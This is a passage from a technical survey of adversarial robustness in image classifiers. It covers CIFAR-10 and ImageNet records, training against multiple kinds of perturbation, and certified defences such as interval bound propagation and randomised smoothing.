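Clean accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points below that of the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench, so much of the original 8-point loss was probably due to a lack of data rather than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the best ordinary classifiers reach almost 100% on CIFAR-10, so the best adversarially trained ones are still less accurate.

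### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times the computation used for their record. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

The prediction of slow progress is much more certain than the exact height of the plateau. Progress was already slow within the range they measured, and they used the fit to choose networks that set records. The plateau lies far outside that range, so its predicted height depends on the chosen formula, which assumes that the loss approaches a constant. Their different versions put that constant at 0.48 or 0.52. The fit also applies to one family of networks and one kind of training, so a better method could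 follow a different curve.

### Attacked images that people misread

An accuracy limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the class on their label. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three people and GPT-4 also rated their confidence as high or low.

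The three people averaged about 64% on these images, and GPT-4 scored 44%. If people recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers note that this is close to the predicted plateau.

The match is less striking than it first appears. The people also misread some of the unaltered pictures, which are small and blurry. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower than on the originals, which puts accuracy on the originals at 85% to 89%. Roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points they fell short of a perfect score would therefore be lost without any attack. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the viewers, so 90.46% doesn't measure how people would do against an attacker who targeted them. The sample was also very small, with only three viewers from the team that did the study.

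The evidence that some images changed their apparent class is stronger. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most viewers saw the same wrong class as the network did. The rest showed no clear object.

This undermines the benchmark's assumption that changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 does not change the true class. It also weakens the reply to Tsipras and colleagues, because two photographs can be far apart even when a small change to one makes it look like something else. To keep the original label for such an image under every permitted change, a network has to ignore a difference that people can see.

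A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is therefore the wrong goal for CIFAR-10. If an attacker can change what at least 727 of the 10,000 test images show, a classifier that matches human judgement should score below 93%. The problem may get worse as defences improve, because successful attacks on robust networks tend to change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which images made to fool robust networks also fooled people more often.

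They suggest removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, which raises their network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid images make a perfect score unrealistic, but they don't explain why networks do so much worse than people. The network also failed on 1,902 images that still passed as valid.

The revised score is also biased upward, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, and removing those could only raise its score. Attacks on another network would produce different images, which someone would have to check. The original test remains more practical for comparing defences, as long as readers don't treat 100% as the goal.

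### ImageNet and vision transformers

ImageNet has larger images than CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, and researchers usually test on it with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared modern convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Both begin with a layer that processes each patch separately, and replacing it with a few small overlapping convolutions improved robustness.

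The study's largest convolutional network, a ConvNeXt-L, reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% under AutoAttack. Two smaller models of roughly equal size were close to each other: a ConvNeXt-B reached 75.9% and 56.1%, and a ViT-B transformer reached 76.3% and 54.7%. A smaller transformer, ViT-S, reached only 48.1% under attack. The choice between convolutional network and transformer therefore mattered less than model size within each design.

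On CIFAR-10, transformers haven't caught up with the best wide residual networks. RobustBench lists the small, medium and large versions of XCiT, a transformer from 2022, at 56.1%, 57.3% and 57.6% robust accuracy. XCiT was trained on far less data than the best wide residual networks, so these results don't show that transformers are worse when data is plentiful.

Much larger training runs have since raised the ImageNet figures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a giant transformer on about a billion web images. To limit computation, they used smaller images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finished with full-size images and stronger attacks. They reported about 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, roughly 11 percentage points above the previous best. Scale was still bringing large gains on ImageNet when progress on CIFAR-10 had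 slowed. The 71% isn't directly comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet attacks were allowed perturbations half as large.

### More images without adversarial training

Large collections of images also improve ordinary classifiers, so adversarial training might become unnecessary. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways, including random perturbations, coloured geometric masks, corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style.

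On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points. The fitted line predicts a success rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by 13.4 points. The two effects overlap because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data.

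Careful selection of images could make up for having fewer of them. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on a curated collection. They succeeded slightly more often against models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these alterations black-box attacks, but they didn't limit the size of the alterations or optimise them against the model. A mask that covers part of a fox tests something different from a change of 8/255 that an attacker computes from the weights. The study shows that ordinary training on more images helps with unusual pictures, but it gives no reason to expect such a model to withstand a white-box attacker. Ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 have almost no accuracy under PGD.

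### The records as of April 2026

In early April 2026, the best confirmed result on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still the 73.71% from 2024. The best CIFAR-100 result listed there was from 2023, when Wang and colleagues reached 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. The leaderboard depends on researchers submitting their models, so a better network may exist elsewhere, but two years without a new CIFAR-10 record fits the slow progress that the scaling laws predict.

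Small gains from a component added after training are not reliable until they have been tested with an adaptive attack. MeanSparse, from 2024, suppresses small variations in the internal values of a finished robust network. Applied to the record-holder, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a new record. But an attack that used BPDA to get gradients through the added step lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. On another network, it raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced this to 68.94%. An earlier defence, which added a differential-equation block to a robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added a transfer attack computed on the network it was based on.

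Another way to handle the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS, also from 2024, blends the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. It reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the large network that Wang and colleagues trained, its accuracy was 1.9 points higher on clean images and 1.0 point lower under attack. It has to run both networks to classify each image.

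AI systems are also starting to look for better training methods. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 140 research problems, one of which was to improve adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. The starting material included working code for PGD training, TRADES and two later methods. The published scores average this problem with seven others on attacks, privacy and related subjects, so they don't show how well any system did on adversarial training itself. The strongest existing methods averaged 45.6 across the eight problems, and the best AI system, GPT-5.4, averaged 39.4. Experts who reviewed submissions from across the benchmark found that the systems mostly recombined the methods they had been shown. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

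## Perturbations the model was not trained on, 2017 to 2026

The records for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 apply to an attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Networks trained with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm often fail badly when an attacker instead rotates a picture, recolours it, or makes large changes to a few pixels. Researchers have protected networks against more kinds of change by training on several at once, but this usually lowers accuracy against the original attack.

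### What the training objective leaves out

In the min-max problem, the attacker picks the worst change from a permitted set S. The loss does not include changes outside S, so even a perfect solution does not guarantee robustness to them.

The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation sets differ more than their small budgets suggest, and neither contains the other. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 (0.0314 × √3,072), more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker limited to that ℓ2 budget could change only 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255, but could also put the whole budget into a single value and change it by about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

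The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, allows even more concentrated attacks. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change 12 values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would take a budget of 96.

### Larger budgets and other norms

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets other than the one used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3, probably because of the threshold filters in the network's first layer. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that these filters switch on at pixel values of about 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a budget of 0.3 can't push them past the lower threshold, but a slightly larger one can push all of them past it at once.

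The MIT group also overestimated the MNIST network's resistance to ℓ2 attacks because it tested with PGD. It reported that the network resisted budgets as large as 4.5, which can confuse even people. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2. It kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses the predicted class and no gradients. All their ℓ2 attacks together reduced accuracy to 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. Under ℓ1 attacks, both networks had about 12% accuracy.

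The thresholds cause this gradient masking. An ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to push 40 black pixels past 0.3, but the filters are off at the start, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to change. Under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the filters hardly ever switch, and PGD can follow the remaining smooth loss. In that setting, a gradient-free attack left accuracy at 98.5%, while PGD lowered it to 91.1%. The network's ℓ∞ robustness therefore looks real, unlike its apparent ℓ2 robustness.

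Protection carries over somewhat better on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, reports that a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03 reached 50.7% accuracy under such attacks. The same network reached 57.3% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, close to the 61.6% of a network trained on ℓ2 attacks, but only 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12.

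The ℓ2 result depends heavily on the budget. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) doubled the ℓ2 budget to 1 and measured 19.2% accuracy for a different ℓ∞-trained network, which had 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

### Rotations, warps and patches

Shifting an image by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can change individual pixel values by far more than the ℓ∞ budget. Where a dark object meets a bright sky, a value might change by 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is 25 times the budget.

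Tramèr and Boneh tested CIFAR-10 networks against shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Their attack tries the combinations one by one, so it needs neither gradients nor weights. A network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Under rotations and shifts, its accuracy was about 9%, judging from their averages, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. When the attacker could choose the more damaging of the two attacks for each picture, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 8.7%.

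Small warps are just as effective. The StAdv attack, which moves pixels by slightly different distances in different parts of the picture, reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network to 4.8%. The network's accuracy under recolouring was much higher, at 54.5%, though this attack also exceeds the perturbation budget used in training.

An attacker can also cover part of the image with a patch. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, but it can change each by the full range of 0 to 1, so the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach 8.7. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people may see the patch clearly and still recognise the object. Training on changes too small to notice therefore gives no assurance against patches.

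### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Some of these failures might be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some are in the artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. In that problem, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse 10,000 weak features but not the one strong feature, which usually equals the label.

An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but not the average of the weak ones, which would take a total change of about 300. A classifier can easily resist each attack alone by relying on the features that attack can't reverse.

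No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features when the true label is +1, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature when the true label is −1. In both cases, the strong feature then usually indicates +1 and the weak ones −1. The two sets of attacked inputs follow the same distribution but need opposite answers, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%, a total that always answering +1 also reaches.

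Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Real images contain many more kinds of features, so the proofs don't determine how severe the conflict is on such images.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways. With L₁ to Lₙ for the losses on one image under n kinds of attack, the "max" method trains on

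max(L₁, …, Lₙ),

and the "avg" method trains on

(L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n.

If an image has a loss of 0.4 under the ℓ∞ attack and 1.2 under the ℓ1 attack, "max" trains only on the ℓ1 version, while "avg" trains on both and averages their losses to get 0.8. Either way, the developer has to run every attack on every image, so the computation needed for attacks grows with the number of attacks.

They also needed a faster ℓ1 attack. The steepest step under the ℓ1 norm changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 20 steps would change at most 20 values. Their version changes between 0.5% and 20% of the values at each step during training.

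On CIFAR-10, "max" training reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ1 budget of 7.8. Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave 16.4%. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the "max" network was 5.3 percentage points less accurate than a network trained only on those attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks, it was 3.7 points less accurate than a network trained only on ℓ1 attacks. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, 0.8 points below that of the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

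A network trained against two separate attacks can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a fraction of the allowed rotation range and the complementary fraction of the ℓ∞ budget on the same image. This reduced the accuracy of a "max" network trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### A combined attack step

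Under "max" training, each attack searches separately, even though a promising change found under one norm might be easier to continue under another. Maini and colleagues merged the searches into one attack. At every step, it uses a single gradient to compute one candidate for each norm from the current change, projects each candidate back to its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

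The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The last column counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
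| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, training with the combined step tripled accuracy when the attacker could choose among three attacks, and lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on clean images and 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks. Its clean accuracy was 9.1 points lower than that of ℓ2 training.

The combined step was also more dependable. "Avg" beat "max" on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on MNIST, where the combined step reached 58.4% accuracy against all three attacks. When Maini and colleagues tried different training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% robust accuracy, while around 40% of the combined-step runs exceeded 50%. The weaker runs mostly failed against an attack that doesn't use gradients, which is another sign of gradient masking.

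### Training on perceptual distance

Adding attacks to a list can't cover an attack that nobody has thought of. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to define the set of changes that people don't notice. They used a distance called LPIPS, which compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each of two pictures. With φ(x) for the network's rescaled internal values,

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

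To check the measure, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across 14,000 judgements covering seven kinds of attack, LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

Perceptual adversarial training works like PGD training, but it limits d instead of the size of the pixel changes. The developer can compute d with the network being trained or with a separate one, such as AlexNet. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2.

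| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| One of the four at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| "Avg" over the four | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| "Max" over the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
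| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training did about as well as "max" training without using any of the four attacks, and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did even better, but its clean accuracy was 15.2 points lower than that of the ℓ∞-trained network. Both versions lost around 20 points under ℓ∞ attacks.

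On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose among five attacks. ℓ2 training reached 12.3% and ℓ∞ training 0.5%. Perceptual training had a clean accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for ℓ∞ training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

Protection against changes that people can't see remains a long way off. The strongest perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed reduced the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 network they tested, including those with perceptual training, to less than 10%.

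### MultiRobustBench

The developers of these methods had each chosen their own test attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on the same nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths each. These included attacks bounded in the three norms, recolouring, warps and changes to JPEG compression, but not patches.

A model's score on each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained specifically on that attack. If the small network gets 60% of images right and the model gets 30%, the score is 50. This keeps very strong attacks, which defeat every network, from dominating the comparison.

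The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained on all three norms with extra data. A model trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images, came second with 65.44, so covering more norms brought little advantage on average. The highest score any model got on its worst attack was 3.30. If the specialist for that attack had 60% accuracy, a score of 3.30 would mean about 2% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The three models with the highest worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16, about 72%.

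Warps and similar distortions were the hardest to resist. On "elastic" distortions, no model scored above 38.48.

Larger networks and datasets helped set the ℓ∞ records, but they may do little against the attacks on which a model is weakest. In separate tests on perceptual training, Dai and colleagues found that residual networks with 18 or 34 layers did better than those with 50 or 101, perhaps because larger networks fit the training attack too closely. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

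### Adding attacks after deployment

A developer who learns of a new attack could retrain from scratch on the old and new attacks together, but the model would stay vulnerable to the new attack until training finished. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing model as the common approach. To save computation, some methods choose one attack at a time, either with fixed probabilities or by favoring attacks that the model resists poorly.

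*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of attacks one after another. The defender may have weaker protection for a limited period after each discovery, but must then protect well against every attack known so far. The models were trained for 100 rounds on the first attack and 10 more at each update. Models fine-tuned only on the new attack lost some of their earlier robustness.

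To limit this, they penalise the distance that an attack moves the class scores h:

λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where C(x) is the set of changes allowed by the attack in use and λ sets the strength. TRADES has a similar penalty on the class probabilities. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances for both, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The bound is less reassuring for an unknown attack, because the developer can reduce only the distance for attacks already on the list.

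One study that trained on ℓ2 attacks, warps and recolouring in sequence on CIFAR-10 reports a 5.48% gain in accuracy against the worst of the three. Using random noise instead of an attack in the training penalty takes less computation and helped in the first round of training, but didn't preserve robustness during fine-tuning. *TaFD* (2026) is among the newer proposals for mixed attacks.

### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

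All of these methods still require someone to choose which changes an attacker may make. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study such rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real system and a motivated attacker. Small-norm budgets often fail this test. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past an automatic filter needs viewers to recognise its content, but nobody will compare it with the original. That attacker can crop the picture, rotate it or add a border, and has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255.

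The usual defence, which Carlini and colleagues also give, is that a narrow, precise problem is a necessary test case, because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic changes. In 2017, before this criticism appeared, Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" and suggested future work on better measures of visual similarity. A fixed budget also lets anyone check a claimed failure, and it allowed researchers to discover that many early defences had only masked their gradients.

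Tests with small perturbation budgets are still useful for rejecting weak defences, but passing one is a much weaker reason to trust a model. An ℓ∞-trained network with 71.0% accuracy on its own test fell to about 9% when the attacker could rotate and shift the picture. A developer protecting a product should start from what the likely attackers can change, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013 when they let their attacker add keywords to a PDF file but not remove them.

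## Other defences against an attacker with white-box access, 2018 to 2026

Developers measure an adversarially trained classifier's robustness by attacking it, and a stronger attack can always lower the result. Some researchers have therefore looked for classifiers whose robustness they can prove. Others leave the classifier unchanged and clean, screen or randomise its inputs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best provable methods guarantee correct classification for about half as many images as the best adversarially trained network classifies correctly under AutoAttack. Most defences without a proof become much less effective once the attacker knows how they work.

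### Interval bounds

A proof of robustness has to cover every permitted change to an image. Exact solvers can do this for small networks but take too long on large ones. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is much faster. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for each neuron's output, one layer at a time.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 0.5) from two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so its normal output is 0.3. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can set a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The sum inside the max is lowest when a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, which gives 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2. It is highest when a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, which gives 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8. Since the max turns negative sums into 0, the neuron's output stays between 0 and 0.8.

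This range is exact, but the ranges in later layers are usually too wide because IBP ignores that neurons share the same pixels. Suppose a second neuron computes the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.8 to 0.8.

The proof succeeds if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. In an ordinary network, the ranges at that layer are far too wide for the proof to succeed, so developers have to train networks that keep them narrow.

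### Certified training

The simplest form of certified training computes the cross-entropy loss on the worst scores that the intervals allow. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, for which PGD gives only a lower bound. Minimising the upper bound narrows the intervals but restricts the network so much that clean accuracy falls.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe two methods that combine the bounds with PGD. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average,

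α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_PGD.

SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point within the budget, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that point. The resulting loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full budget, so training does not prove that the classifier is robust. After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove this by splitting the problem into cases until it settles them all or runs out of time.

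*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the PGD part with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives to clean ones. The table compares networks trained with this method, called AD-CERT, with their teachers on CIFAR-10.

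| Budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers' verified accuracies of zero are based on ten images each, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. The teachers may well be robust on many images, but the verifier could not prove it. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, the verified accuracy is within a percentage point of the accuracy measured under attack, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most a point. This guarantee comes with a loss of 20 points of clean accuracy.

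These networks have only seven layers and trained without generated images, which partly explains why they fall short of adversarial training's 73.71% record. The comparison with the teachers is fairer, and it suggests that certified training is a reasonable choice at 2/255 but sacrifices a lot of accuracy at 8/255.

Progress at the larger budget has been very slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain IBP reaches 35.28% at 8/255, about half a point below AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods equally carefully and also found that progress at larger budgets has stalled. They criticise the common practice of choosing training settings on the test images. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse, so many published figures are probably somewhat too high.

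Verification also takes a lot of computation. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of settings.

Once the classifier is deployed, the developer can run the verifier on each incoming image. If the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that image, and the attacker moved the image by at most ε, then the original image would have received the same answer. An attacker who moves the image by more than ε can push it deep into another class's region, where the verifier will certify the wrong answer.

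### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods give bounds that are too loose on networks large enough for ImageNet, and they have to be adapted to the network's architecture. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that these methods worked with only a few architectures until very recently. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids these problems by treating the network as a black box and counting its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

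Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of x. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

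The formula works because moving the image slightly barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Cohen and colleagues show that the least robust f consistent with these probabilities is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Even for that f, a change of 0.5 lowers the top class's share only from 90% to 61%. At 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

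Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set the estimate low enough to leave a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. The number of copies also limits the radius that the method can certify. If the classifier gives every copy the same label, the limit is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and only about 1.5σ with 100.

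On ImageNet, their classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12%. Certification took 110 seconds per image. Prediction without certification, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gave no answer on 12% of unmodified images. An attacker can increase that share by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius.

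An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also a small budget for a large photograph. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image equally, each can move by only a third of one brightness step out of 255. Researchers usually test adversarial training on ImageNet against changes of up to four steps per value, so its results and the certificates cover quite different attacks.

### Adversarial training for smoothed classifiers

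Smoothing needs an f that copes well with noise, and Cohen and colleagues simply trained it on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. At each step they attack the smoothed classifier by maximising

−ln( (1/m) Σ F(x′ + δᵢ)_y ),

where F(·)_y is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over m noise draws δᵢ. They then train f on noisy copies of the resulting image.

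The attacker has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. An attacker who averages the two losses can roughly double the total by pushing 0.01 down to 0.0001, although this hardly changes the average probability. An attacker who averages the probabilities first gains much more by lowering the 0.9.

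On ImageNet, this training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training of f did noticeably worse because it doesn't prepare the network for noise. A weak attack during training leads to smaller certified radii but can't make a certificate false, because the proof uses only the votes of the finished classifier.

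Later researchers put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. This has raised certified accuracy further but requires considerably more computation. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million on every noisy copy. It also chooses σ for each image, because a fixed σ works better at either small radii or large ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) applies adversarial training to the classifier behind the denoiser. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

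*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification. It also reports 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. But the method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. Unless the approximation's error has a proven limit, the result is an estimate of robustness and shouldn't count as a certificate.

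### Lipschitz-constrained classifiers

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. A developer who knows L for a network can use the gap between its output scores to calculate a distance that the input can move without changing the predicted class.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) applies this to prototype classifiers. A network maps each image to a point, and the classifier picks the class whose stored example, or prototype, is nearest. If the nearest correct prototype is 3 units away and the nearest wrong one is 5, the point can move by (5 − 3)/2 = 1 unit before the answer can change. If the network is 2-Lipschitz, the image can move by 0.5 before the answer can change. In general, if the network is L-Lipschitz, a margin of ε at the output guarantees a margin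 of at least ε/L at the input.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant L is difficult. Computing it exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, and a network that gives every image the same output satisfies any limit. One solution is to build the network only from parts that can't stretch distances. SortNet, which is built this way, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below AD-CERT's.

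Khan and colleagues use a penalty instead. For every training image, they draw one noisy neighbour and raise the loss if the distance between the network's two outputs is more than L = 0.032 times the distance between the two inputs. This takes far less computation than PGD training. But on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit at the end of training, with an average ratio of 0.081. The largest ratio must be higher, and random sampling will probably miss it. They therefore call their robustness empirical.

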